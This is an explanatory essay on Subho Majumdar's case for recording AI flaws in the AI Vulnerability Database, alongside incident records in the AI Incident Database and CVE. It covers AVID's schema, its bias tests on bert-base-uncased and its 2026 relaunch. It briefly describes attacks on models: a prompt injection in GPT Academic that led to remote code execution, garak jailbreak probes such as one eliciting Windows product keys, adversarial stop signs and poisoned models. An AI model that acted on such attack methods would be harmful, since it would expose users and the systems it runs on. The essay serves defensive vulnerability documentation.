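# Subho Majumdar on recording AI vulnerabilities as well as AI incidents

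## Why Majumdar wants flaws recorded as well as harms

Subho Majumdar is a machine-learning scientist and a founder of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source catalogue of how AI models, datasets and systems fail. AVID dates from 2022, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)* (2025), and its parent body is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a US nonprofit. Other public databases collect cases in which AI has hurt people. Majumdar wants developers to have a record of flaws as well, including those that have not yet hurt anyone, in a structured form that outsiders can check.

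After a doctorate in statistics at the University of Minnesota, Majumdar worked at AT&T Labs, the software company Splunk, the streaming service Twitch and the insurer GEICO, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He also helped found the Trustworthy ML Initiative and Bias Buccaneers, a group that runs prize competitions for finding bias in AI models. His website, *Subho Majumdar, PhD* (2025), lists him as co-founder and head of AI at Vijil, a startup that sells companies tools for testing and controlling AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). He therefore has a commercial stake in AI testing as well as a public-interest one, which is relevant to his argument for recording its results.

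### Flaws, harms and the words for them

Suppose an online shop gives every order its own page, with the order number in the web address, but the programmers forget to check who is requesting the page. Anyone who changes the number can see a stranger's name, address and purchases. This flaw exists from the day the shop opens. The harm comes later, if at all, on the day somebody copies ten thousand addresses and sells them. Because the flaw is in a specific place in the code, a programmer can reproduce it on demand and fix it before there is any victim.

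The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms rather than flaws. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. AIID's editors record the allegation without ruling on whether it is true. They also ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. An event counts as a near harm only if some outside intervention prevented the harm, such as a bank clerk stopping a customer from sending money to a fraudster who used a cloned voice. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does not count if nobody relies on it.

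AIID's editors ran into the limits of this definition early. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called it "eventy", because a risk has to turn into a harm before it qualifies. One of their examples was a news story about small changes to street signs that fool machine-learning algorithms. They kept it out of the incident list because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. (AIID has since had a separate category, the "issue", for harms that have yet to occur.)

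AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines AI vulnerabilities to include unintentional failures as well as security holes that an attacker can exploit. These failures include demographic bias in a dataset or model, incomplete or poor data, and models whose output changes greatly when the input changes slightly. By this definition, a speech recogniser that makes twice as many errors with one accent as with another has a vulnerability, even if no attacker is involved.

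The definition is deliberately broad, but it sets no threshold above which a weakness counts, and nearly every model is a little biased and a little fragile. In "Standards for LLM Security", his chapter in *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), edited by Kucharavy, Plancherel and colleagues, Majumdar asked for standard definitions of vulnerabilities, incidents and issues in AI. In 2026 he wrote in *What's New in AVID*, the post that announced the database's relaunch, that the field still had no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. For now, AVID therefore creates no new vulnerability entries and files every submission as a report, meaning a record of one concrete occurrence.

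The word "incident" is not much better defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The distinction between flaws and harms has wider support than any of the terms for it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates AI incidents from AI hazards in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm.

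### The argument, step by step

The case for recording flaws is spread across several texts. Majumdar signed AVID's launch post, the relaunch post and the book chapter. The FAQ and the technical documentation are unsigned and give the project's collective view, which he presumably shares, though he may not have written them.

The argument begins with the FAQ's claim that practitioners have to ship models with "very little structured, reproducible information on their downstream risks". Speaking for himself in an interview for Orange's *The bounty hunters gunning for algorithmic bias*, Majumdar made a related complaint, that companies have extensive guidelines on how AI should work "but no one knows how to apply them". In his 2024 chapter, he said the same of two US government documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he thought lacked steps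 for putting them into practice. By 2026 his worry had become speed, because developers with AI coding tools were shipping so many new capabilities a day that security and safety researchers could hardly track the limits of those capabilities. He gives no figures for any of this, so it carries the weight of testimony from someone who has worked inside several of the companies concerned.

The argument that a database of harms would not fill the gap depends on two points that neither Majumdar nor the FAQ spells out. A harm record comes after the damage, and it often fails to identify the model or dataset at fault. The first point follows from AIID's definition, except for near harms. The second is an inference from how AIID works. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an analysis of AI reporting systems, describes AIID as a repository of incidents that have appeared in the news media, and a journalist has little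 reason to find out which version of which model a company was running. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to enter the product or model "when known", but they do not say how often it is unknown. AVID comes closest to making the argument in the FAQ, which describes AIID as holding case studies of failures in deployed systems and AVID as adding reproducible details "down to specific models and datasets".

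A story Majumdar told Orange shows why the timing matters. He and his colleagues studied a model that cropped images automatically. It worked for a few days before they realised it was reframing pictures of women in compromising ways. It had presumably tended to do this from the start, and a test on a few hundred photographs of women might have exposed the flaw before anyone used the tool. The flaw could then have been recorded without waiting for the first woman to complain, which is when an incident record would begin.

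AVID states outright that other people can check and reuse a flaw record. Its FAQ gives the example of published bias measurements for bert-base-uncased, a language model that anyone can download. A team about to build on that model can look up its known problems instead of discovering them in production. AVID's *Introduction*, part of the documentation, likewise says that developers will be able to see the risks in particular models and datasets before building on them. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar named the aim as "transparent and reproducible evaluations" and asked for the details needed to repeat a test, such as information about the model, the measurements and the benchmarks.

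In the launch post, Majumdar wrote that reports can "potentially" be more reproducible than the higher-level vulnerability entries, depending on the references that come with them. A report is therefore reproducible only if its author supplied enough detail. The models themselves can also make reproduction difficult. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), which proposes a different AI vulnerability database, notes that traditional software gives static, predictable outputs, while an AI system's outputs can vary and can shift with new data or adjustments to the algorithm.

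Since its relaunch, AVID has covered both downloaded models and models that companies serve over the internet. The claim about checking and reuse is much stronger for downloaded models. The file stays the same, and a tester can run the same prompts many times and report a failure rate instead of a single bad answer. A company may change a model it serves over the internet, leaving earlier records of a version that no longer exists.

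Finally, a record of flaws lets developers share what they find. If every team tests in private, each has to find the same faults for itself. The FAQ describes developers freely sharing risk evaluations of widely used models and datasets. Majumdar, writing under his own name in the relaunch post, goes further. He wants AVID to collect results from open-source scanners and audit tools and pass them on to developers, so that record-keeping becomes part of building an AI system "rather than an afterthought". Companies may not contribute what they know about their own products. The FAQ answers that they don't have to, because a database of known problems in open models is useful without their help. That is true, but flaws in private systems would then be recorded only if outsiders found them.

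### What ARVA told the US government

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. Carol Anderson, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Nathan Butters and Majumdar made the argument in a reply for ARVA on 12 June. Anderson summarised the reply in *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*.

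ARVA took computer security as its model. Security workers share information through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a programme that gives each publicly known software flaw a common name, and through public collections such as the US National Vulnerability Database. ARVA wanted an equivalent for AI with a wider remit, including "silent, unintentional failures" in matters such as discrimination, reliability and human rights. Somebody usually notices eventually when a hacker steals a shop's data, but a model that turns down slightly too many applicants from one district may run for years without producing an event for anyone to report.

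ARVA's proposal to the government covered both flaws and harms. Its list of core components for an open AI vulnerability database includes "incident and vulnerability reports", with severity scores and remedies where these exist. The list also includes a shared classification of risks, technical standards that other organisations can build on, and a transparent process for deciding disputed cases. This is consistent with AVID's documentation, which describes AVID as an extension of existing collections, including AIID, and a bridge between them.

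The comment also addressed the risk that disclosing a flaw nobody has exploited will help an attacker. Records of harms mostly avoid this risk, because little is left to disclose once a harm has been in the newspapers. ARVA recommended telling the company first wherever there is evidence that it will take the report seriously and fix the problem. It said that public disclosures made without first warning the company should go through an adjudicating body, which would also explain the flaw to the people it might affect and give them a way to contest the system. ARVA could not point to an existing body of this kind. Blili-Hamelin then worked on part of the problem in a 2023–24 project at Columbia University, which the Brown Institute's *AVID* describes as an effort to design a community-led editorial process and governance structure for the database.

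NTIA eventually responded in its *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, which listed modelling AI vulnerability disclosure on CVE among several "sound ideas that merit further consideration" but did not commit to it. The registries the agency recommended in March 2024 were for high-risk AI deployments, incidents and audits, as Axios reported in *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024), and did not include one for flaws.

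### Do flaws predict harms?

Majumdar argues for recording flaws as well as incidents, so the argument does not depend on incident records being bad. Incident records have uses that flaw records cannot serve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* lists some of them: surfacing risks that nobody had thought to test for, checking whether safety measures worked, and estimating risk for insurers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives AIID's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur, and names CVE as an inspiration. A developer who reads only about flaws learns what can go wrong, but little about which failures actually hurt people or how badly.

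Majumdar's case does not establish that recorded flaws predict harms. The launch post, the relaunch post, the chapter and AVID's FAQ contain no evidence on this. McGregor and colleagues write that people can prevent many issues from developing into incidents, which is plausible, but they do not count how many. Whether flaws predict harms matters because testing capacity is limited. If the flaws that are easy to measure are mostly harmless, a growing database could lead developers to fix those instead of the harmful ones.

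Following models over time could provide evidence on whether flaws predict incidents. A researcher would take models with a recorded flaw of some kind, such as a tendency to leak private data, and count how many were later involved in an incident of the same kind. The researcher would compare them with models that had passed the same test and were in similar use. Similar use is essential because popular models are tested more and have more accidents, which would make flaws look predictive even if they were not.

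One could also count the incidents that had a matching flaw record early enough for the deployer to have seen it beforehand. By itself, that count would overstate the database's usefulness, because once scanners have produced records for every well-known model, almost any incident will have some earlier entry that seems to fit.

Neither study would show whether the records change anything. To find that out, somebody would have to compare teams that consult flaw records when choosing a model with teams that do not, and see whose systems fail less. All three designs depend on matching a flaw to a harm in the same version of the same model, but AIID's editors can enter the model only when a source names it.

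## How a failure becomes an AVID record

AVID keeps two classes of record. According to its *Database* page, a report covers a single occurrence of a failure, and a vulnerability entry covers a failure that recurs. In the original design, people sent in reports and AVID's volunteers grouped related ones under a vulnerability entry. AVID now adds only reports, but people still follow much the same steps to record a failure.

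### From a failure to a report

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's medical letter, and the summary leaves out an allergy to penicillin. The tester should save whatever another person would need to reproduce the failure: the letter with the patient's details removed, the exact request, the answer, the model's full name and version, the company that served it, and the date. Some of this may be impossible to recover a month later.

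The tester then has to decide how strong the evidence is. AVID's *Base Classes* sets out four report types. An Issue is a qualitative judgement from one sample or a handful, such as the single bad summary. An Advisory is also qualitative but draws on several incidents, such as the same omission at three clinics. A Measurement needs a number, plus the data and metric behind it. If the tester ran 500 letters that each mentioned an allergy, and the chatbot left the allergy out of 30 summaries, the 6% omission rate would be a Measurement. It would become a Detection if it crossed a threshold, such as a 1% limit the clinic had set beforehand, or if a statistical test marked it as critical.

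These types reflect how strong the evidence for a failure is, not how dangerous the failure is. A single case of a missing allergy may matter more than a statistically well-supported preference for one pronoun over another. AVID's "Issue" is unrelated to the AIID category of the same name.

AVID's *Auxiliary Classes* explains the main fields. The full schemas are in the 2023 source code of *Report AI Vulnerability Research*, AVID's small web app for drafting reports.

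| Field | What goes in it | Record class |
|---|---|---|
| `data_type`, `data_version` | The name of the database and the version of the data | Both |
| `metadata` | The record's ID | Both |
| `affects` | Developer, deployer, and the name and type (dataset, model or system) of each affected artefact | Both |
| `problemtype` | The kind of source (for example a CVE entry or a language model evaluation), the report type and a description of the problem | Both |
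| `metrics` | The name of each metric, the threshold or statistical test, and the results | Report only |
| `references` | Links to articles, code, screenshots or other evidence | Both |
| `description` | A short summary | Both |
| `impact` | Taxonomy tags | Both |
| `credit` | Whoever found the failure | Both |
| `reported_date` | Date of the report | Report only |
| `reports` | ID, type and name of each attached report | Vulnerability only |
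| `published_date`, `last_modified_date` | Dates of publication and last change | Vulnerability only |

The software checks the form of a record much more than its content. It accepts only permitted values for fields such as the report type, but it can't check whether the author picked the right one. In the 2023 code, most of a report's main fields can stay empty. An artefact has a type and a name but no separate version, so the author has to put the version in the name. Prompts, model settings and the number of repeats also have no fields of their own, so they belong in the results or a linked reference.

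The tester also tags the report. AVID's own taxonomy has two parts, which its *Taxonomy Library* calls views. The effect view, meant for auditors, divides failures into three domains, Security, Ethics and Performance, and each domain into numbered categories, such as S0100 for software vulnerabilities and E0101 for group fairness. The lifecycle view, meant for developers, has six stages from an older standard for data-mining projects: business understanding (L01), data understanding (L02), data preparation (L03), model development (L04), evaluation (L05) and deployment (L06). The three domains and six stages give 18 broad combinations. One record can have several tags.

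The missing allergy fits under Performance. The stage is harder to choose, because it could mean when the flaw arose or when somebody found it. AVID seems to use the second meaning, since it has tagged gender bias in a finished language model as "Evaluation", although the bias presumably came from the training data.

According to AVID's *Community*, people can submit a report through an online form or a pull request, which is a proposed change to AVID's files on the code-hosting site GitHub. The AVID team then reviews the report, credits the submitter and, in the original procedure, attaches the report to a new or existing vulnerability entry. AVID's *Backend* describes a plan to handle reports, and challenges to them, publicly on GitHub. It also invites companies to adapt the schema for private databases and pass selected records on to the public one. Neither page lists what reviewers should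 check, so it is hard to know how thoroughly an accepted record was checked.

A third way to submit a report may become available. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a single form with six required fields that can address one report to several developers and databases, including AVID. In July 2026 the form was still a demo that delivered to only a few organisations, so a tester who wants a record in AVID should use AVID's own form or GitHub.

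### A worked example: gender bias in bert-base-uncased

AVID-2022-V001 is a vulnerability entry about gender bias in how the language model bert-base-uncased completes sentences. AVID (2022) published it on 23 December 2022 with the tags Ethics, E0101 (group fairness) and L05 (evaluation). It credited Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model.

Two reports belong to it, AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0003, both Detections. AVID's older documentation wrongly lists R0001 and R0002, and the OECD's catalogue page *AI Vulnerability Database* repeats the error. R0002 records a test of a different model, xlm-roberta-base.

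R0001 uses HONEST, a score for hurtful sentence completions. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy had language models complete template sentences and found words from a lexicon of hurtful words in 4.3% of the completions. This figure is not AVID's result for bert-base-uncased. AVID added a two-sample z-test of proportions. Its 2023 code compares the rates of hurtful completions for female and male subjects in each of ten categories of words, and treats a p-value below 0.05 as significant bias. AVID presumably applied the same tests in 2022, since the titles of R0001 and R0003 match the code's templates.

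R0003 uses WinoBias, a dataset of sentences about people identified by their occupations. The model fills in a pronoun, and AVID's code calculates a bias score for each sentence:

bias = 2 × (*m* / (*m* + *f*) − 0.5)

Here *m* is the probability the model gives to the male pronoun and *f* is the probability it gives to the female one. The score runs from −1 (always female) through 0 (even) to +1 (always male). A sentence with *m* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2 scores 0.6. The code averages the scores over all sentences and uses a one-sample z-test, again with a cut-off of 0.05, to check whether the average differs from zero.

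So the threshold is a p-value of 0.05 in both cases, but neither the page for V001 nor the page for R0003 gives the scores. The R0003 page has a description, three references and the names of the two WinoBias datasets (AVID, 2022). The schema has a place for results, so the data file behind the page may contain them. A reader could also download the model and rerun the test, but would have no published figure to compare with the result.

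The missing numbers matter because the tests are weaker than the word "Detection" suggests. The code's standard text for a HONEST report mentions significant bias in "one lexical category", but there are ten categories. If a model had no bias and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A p-value of 0.0001 would still be strong evidence of bias after ten tests, but a p-value of 0.04 would not.

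R0003 describes a bias about professions that reinforces gender stereotypes, but the WinoBias test averages over all sentences, which measures whether the model leans towards one gender overall. A model that always wrote "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses could average near zero. A model that slightly preferred "he" for every job would produce a Detection if there were enough sentences. Bert-base-uncased may well be biased in the way AVID describes, but the entry doesn't give enough information to tell how biased it is, or in what way.

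### The 2026 relaunch

AVID originally covered any machine-learning model or system. In the relaunch post, Majumdar narrowed the scope to four groups of general-purpose AI: generative models that anyone can download, models and assistants that companies serve over the internet, tools and libraries for developers, and finished applications and agents. AVID kept its older records as "legacy entries".

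The larger change is that AVID's software kit, avidtools, now has importers that turn other people's data into AVID reports. One fetches published software flaws by their CVE number. Another reads the results of garak, an open-source scanner that sends sets of test prompts (probes) to a language model and scores the answers with small programs called detectors. Users can convert a scan into AVID's format with a single command, according to garak's *report (AVID)*, and garak's developers have already tagged each probe with AVID categories. A third importer reads the logs of Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. It extracts the model's details, the scores and the source of the dataset, and standardises company names so that one developer doesn't appear under several spellings.

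Majumdar's favourite addition is a tool that drafts a report from a single web address. Almost all of AVID's early submitters had found the long form a burden, and the tool fills in the fields from the page. The 2023 web app was meant to copy only a research paper's title and abstract into a report, leaving the user to choose the report type and tags. Majumdar calls the new tool's reports "submission-ready" and doesn't mention a step at which a person has to check them.

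AVID also now lets a record have labels from other taxonomies alongside AVID tags, and organisations can add their own taxonomies in MISP, a standard format for sharing them. For example, AVID (2026) built AVID-2026-R1113 from a 2022 CVE entry. It describes a flaw in Deeplearning4J, a toolkit for building neural networks, whose tests and examples may point to online storage that nobody has claimed. AVID tagged the record S0100 and L06. The record also has a score of 5.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the security industry's severity scale, and a code from CWE, a list of common software weaknesses. Security teams can sort by severity and AI teams by lifecycle stage without learning each other's schemes.

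R1113 also shows some side effects of importing. Its number begins with 2026, but its reported date is November 2022, so the year in an AVID number is not necessarily the year of the flaw. Its credits are blank. Its type is Advisory, which AVID defines as based on several incidents, but the record describes a single software flaw. The importer probably caused this mismatch, since the 2023 version of its code gave that type to every CVE entry. Readers can therefore infer little about the strength of the evidence from the "Advisory" type on an imported CVE record. The narrower scope is also fairly flexible. AVID includes Deeplearning4J, a general toolkit for deep learning, for the stated reason that people use it in AI pipelines.

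### Reports without a parent entry

The old vulnerability entries support AVID's decision to add no more until the field agrees on a definition. The entries from 2022 and 2023 include bias in bert-base-uncased alongside "Security Robot Drowns Itself in a Fountain" and "Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona". By the definitions AVID uses elsewhere, the first is a weakness in a model and the other two are events. AVID would have had to separate the two kinds before adding hundreds of scanner results to the same list.

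The halt still has drawbacks. V001 let readers see two tests of one model in one place and cite them by a single number. Six reports from March 2026 (AVID-2026-R0703 to R0708) give six models' results on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in answers to questions, but no parent entry connects them. AVID also filed one model's results on garak's "encoding" probes as fifteen separate reports. The model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, could have fifteen weaknesses or one weakness that fifteen probes detected, and an editor writing a parent entry would have had to decide which. Corrections are also harder to follow, because the 2023 schema gives only vulnerability entries a "last modified" date.

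AVID could recover much of this without settling what counts as a vulnerability. It could group reports that share a benchmark or a family of probes under a neutral heading. The software would need some work first, because avidtools can turn a report into a new vulnerability entry but can't add a report to an existing one, according to AVID's *Datamodels*.

### How a record goes wrong

Scanner results often come without a threshold. In AVID-2026-R0290, AVID (2026) recorded a garak scan of gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model from OpenAI. Two detectors scored the same 127 answers. The model passed every time on one detector, for a score of 100, and 67 times on the other, for a score of 52.8. The page doesn't indicate which detector matters more or what score would be acceptable. The accompanying text mentions counting failures, but the table counts passes, so a hurried reader could think a score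 of 100 means that every answer failed.

Small samples make this worse. AVID-2026-R0547 (AVID, 2026), a record from a scan of the model LFM2-24B-A2B, is based on three attempts. One detector passed all three and the other passed one, which the page lists as 33.3%. With one pass in three independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 1% to 91%. A tester can avoid most of these problems by deciding before the scan which detector counts and what score is too low, and by running enough attempts to estimate the pass rate more precisely.

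A missing version is a more lasting problem, because it can make a record impossible to check. In its 2025 evaluations of one OpenAI model, AVID named it as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which includes the date of the version. In AVID-2026-R0703, AVID (2026) named the model only as gpt-5-nano. OpenAI serves this model over the internet, so a later tester who got a different score could not tell whether the model had changed or the first test had been wrong. The tester should record the dated version where the company offers one, and always the date of the test. The date in AVID's form is the date of the report, which can be much later than the test.

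The last kind of error is a field that nobody checked. AVID (2026) describes the probe behind AVID-2026-R0574 as a test of whether a model can be led to produce ethnic slurs, but the probe is called grandma.Win10, and its main detector, productkey.Win5x5, looks for Windows product keys. Garak has a separate probe for slurs in the same family, so a program or a person probably copied the description from there. The scores may be accurate, but anyone searching AVID for evidence about slurs would find this record and misread it. AVID's software could not have caught the mistake, since the description is ordinary text in the right field. A person comparing the description with the detector's name would have seen it in a few seconds. Someone also needs to check reports drafted from a web address against the original page before submitting them.

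## Choosing between AVID, the AI Incident Database and CVE

A tester with a well-documented failure still has to decide where to file it. CVE helps people fix software flaws, the AI Incident Database helps them learn from harm, and AVID overlaps with both.

### How CVE works

The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, leads CVE but has delegated the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). There were about 120 CNAs in 2020, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). MITRE and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, oversee the CNAs and report to the CVE Board, according to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*. Each CNA has a defined scope, which for a software company is often its own products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. CNAs of last resort handle vulnerabilities that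 no other CNA covers.

The official definition of a vulnerability is narrow. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA, quotes it as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware that, when exploited, damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. A leaked customer list is a loss of confidentiality and a crashed server is a loss of availability, but a screening model that recommends too few women for interviews doesn't obviously fit any of the three.

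CNAs have some freedom in applying the definition. Under the 2020 rules that Spring and colleagues examined, a CNA had to accept a problem as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. It was supposed to accept a problem that broke the product's security policy, and could accept one that only had a negative impact. The current edition, which the CVE Program (2026) put into force on 25 August, still has a section on CNA judgement. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast with three CVE Board members, described assignment as technology neutral, so the rules don't exclude AI products as such.

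NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), not CVE, although AVID's texts refer to "NIST CVEs". The NVD accepts only flaws that already have a CVE number and adds severity scores to them. The scores follow CVSS, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage would follow in a reasonable worst case. A CNA can also put its own score in the CVE record.

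A CVE number has practical consequences. When US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the NVD, according to Spring and colleagues. Commercial scanners also look up installed software by CVE number.

### How AIID works

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is built from published sources. An editor files a news story or court document as a report and attaches it to an incident ID, which identifies one event and carries AIID's own short account of it. Other news stories and later lawsuits about the event become additional reports under the same ID. For example, AIID groups stories from The Verge, Gizmodo, CNN and CNBC about a fatal Uber crash under a single incident.

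By 2022, some reports did not fit this structure. AIID had at least nine reports of Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but no known case of the system misidentifying anyone. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "issue" for such reports, defined as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They credited CVE with the idea of separating risks from events. They also foresaw that if the checkpoint system began misidentifying people, editors wouldn't be able to write up every case separately. Editors can instead record a "variant", a further event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms, under the original incident's number.

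The editors' guide of October 2026 keeps these categories. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, an identifiable system, adequate evidence, and harm or near harm that the AI system helped to cause. By default, they exclude demonstrations of attacks that have harmed nobody and benchmark failures that stay inside testing. A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack counts as an issue.

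AIID's incident list therefore excludes most of what AVID now collects. The two databases overlap on issues, but an AIID issue is a source document with a label. The guide's submission form has fields for the source's title, authors, dates and text, but none for a metric or a test result.

### Where AVID differs from both

AVID's identifiers follow CVE's pattern of a prefix, a year and a number. AVID groups reports under vulnerability entries, much as AIID groups reports under incidents. Each AVID report should record a separate occurrence or test, whereas all the AIID reports on an incident describe the same event and may repeat the same police statement. Ten AVID reports under one entry are therefore much better evidence that a flaw is real than ten AIID reports on one incident. The closest AIID equivalent to an AVID vulnerability entry is an incident together with its variants.

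AVID resembles CVE even less. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to decide how many flaws it is looking at, mainly by asking whether each can be fixed independently. Two web browsers with the same kind of bug therefore get two CVE numbers. AVID gives each report a number without deciding how many flaws it covers.

### Three cases

GPT Academic is an open-source tool for academic work with language models. One of its plugins has a model write code, and the server runs that code without isolating it from the rest of the system. An attacker could therefore run malicious code on the server by prompting the model to write it. The bug-reporting platform huntr, acting as the CNA, numbered the flaw CVE-2024-10954 and scored it 8.8, according to the CVE Program's *Prompt Injection Leading to RCE in binary-husky/gpt_academic Plugin `manim`* (2025). NIST gave the same score, according to Enginsight's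 *CVE-2024-10954*. CISA added that a proof of concept existed and that the technical impact would be total.

AVID (2026) copied the description and huntr's score into AVID-2026-R0018. It added tags for software vulnerabilities and deployment, and classed the affected artefact as a system, but left out CISA's assessment. Neither record includes the version that fixed the flaw, which users of the tool most need to know. The flaw belongs in CVE because it is in code that somebody can repair. The AVID report makes the flaw easier to find among other AI failures but adds no evidence. AIID could accept it as an issue, or as an incident if somebody used the flaw to do harm.

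The altered stop sign is harder to place. AIID kept it off its incident list in 2022, and under the 2026 guide a paper about it would count as an issue. It probably wouldn't get a CVE number. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA discusses a stop sign that a model reads as a speed limit sign, and blames the application for failing to catch the altered input. AVID's definition covers it, since the AVID FAQ lists high sensitivity to small changes in the input. A useful AVID report would name one classifier and its version, link to the altered images and give the failure rate. The general finding that such attacks work fits better as an AIID issue.

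AVID lists the Uber crash as a vulnerability, AVID-2022-V005, though it is clearly an incident and should be the simplest of the three cases. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system active killed a 49-year-old pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

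The entry probably came from AIID. A related entry, on Uber cars running red lights, has the vulnerability class "AIID Incident", is credited to Sean McGregor of AIID, and has no attached reports (AVID, 2023). Another entry with the same class and credit concerns a disputed algorithm for evaluating New York teachers, but its details field contains the text about the Uber cars (AVID, 2023). AVID seems to have imported a batch of incidents and filed them as vulnerabilities without rewriting them.

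In practice, a record's place in AVID has depended partly on where the data came from. The FAQ says that AVID stores "system-level failures", so including the crash may have been deliberate, but nobody can reproduce a death. To turn the crash into a vulnerability record, somebody would have to identify the weakness in the driving system, the software version that had it and a way to test for it. The weakness might be that the system poorly predicts where people will walk when they cross away from a crosswalk. Such a record could warn anyone else testing the same software, which "Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona" can't do.

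### Can a model's behaviour be a vulnerability?

NVIDIA thinks a model itself can almost never have a vulnerability, at least for CVE's purposes. It sorts proposed CVEs for models into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviours such as bias or memorised training data, and thinks only the software flaws clearly deserve a CVE number. NVIDIA compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker may be able to extract the data through the website's search box, but the fault is in the website, because the database is working as designed.

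NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property? Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the known types of attack. Its one possible exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned in training, since others can track the poisoned file as a distinct object.

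This is a good argument against filling CVE with entries that nobody can act on, but a weaker one against recording model behaviour anywhere. All models may be open to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but if jailbreaks succeed 2% of the time on one model and 60% on another, a buyer would want to know. NVIDIA also warns against "cataloging every statistical property as a vulnerability", which applies to AVID if it treats every imperfect scanner score as a flaw.

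Spring and colleagues, several of whom worked at the CERT Coordination Center, a CNA at Carnegie Mellon University, had already considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers. Their first example was gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The center had published a note warning that classifiers trained this way are open to attacks that force wrong answers. They concluded that the flaw deserved a CVE number under a literal reading of the 2020 rules. When they tried scoring it with CVSS, they got the maximum of 10.0, because the worst case for an algorithm includes every car and robot that uses it. They suspected that CVSS was at fault. Some of the center's analysts preferred to call the problem a general weakness, since nobody owns gradient descent and nobody knew how to fix the flaw.

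Spring and colleagues then considered assigning CVE numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from two well-known systems for detecting people in images. A CVE for a particular model would allow more specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a print. But they said every trained model of the time was vulnerable to a well-informed attacker, so every release would come with open CVEs, most with critical scores. Researchers might then stop sharing models. They made no final recommendation.

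Spring and colleagues did find one possible precedent in CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID vulnerability that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA could answer that the CVE number belongs to Face ID, a product, but Apple repaired the models. The precedent doesn't help with most of what AVID adds to CVE. Spring and colleagues set fairness aside as separate from security, so even their most generous reading of the rules would exclude AVID's bias records.

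AIID's objection goes further than NVIDIA's. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) argue that CVE works because a flaw in code exists "at rest", before anyone is harmed. In their view, failures unrelated to security are different. A hiring model trained on biased records faithfully reproduces the patterns in its data, and it does harm only when somebody uses it for a task it can't handle reliably. They also consider a model's name a poor guide to risk, because a popular model collects incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant warning for a new project may come from a different model used for a similar task. They recommend matching incidents by intended use, with a method from Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors AIID and employs Kornilova.

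A possible defence of AVID is that a tendency can be measured before a system is used. If a speech recogniser makes more errors on one accent, anyone with the model and the recordings can check this before a company installs it in a call centre and any harm occurs.

This answers the claim that there is nothing to record at rest, but it doesn't show that the tendency is a defect. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a vision system that confuses red and green, which matters far more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. The measurement could be identical in both places, but whether the confusion is a vulnerability depends on the use, or at least on a threshold that somebody chose with a use in mind.

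Whether something is a security flaw can also depend on how a system is used. Spring and colleagues point out that stickers on stop signs were no threat to machine-learning systems until there were self-driving cars. Still, "measurement" is a safer word than "vulnerability" for a test result without a stated use. AVID's schema has no separate field for intended use, so the report's author should state it in the description, along with the reason for any threshold.

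### Warning the developer first

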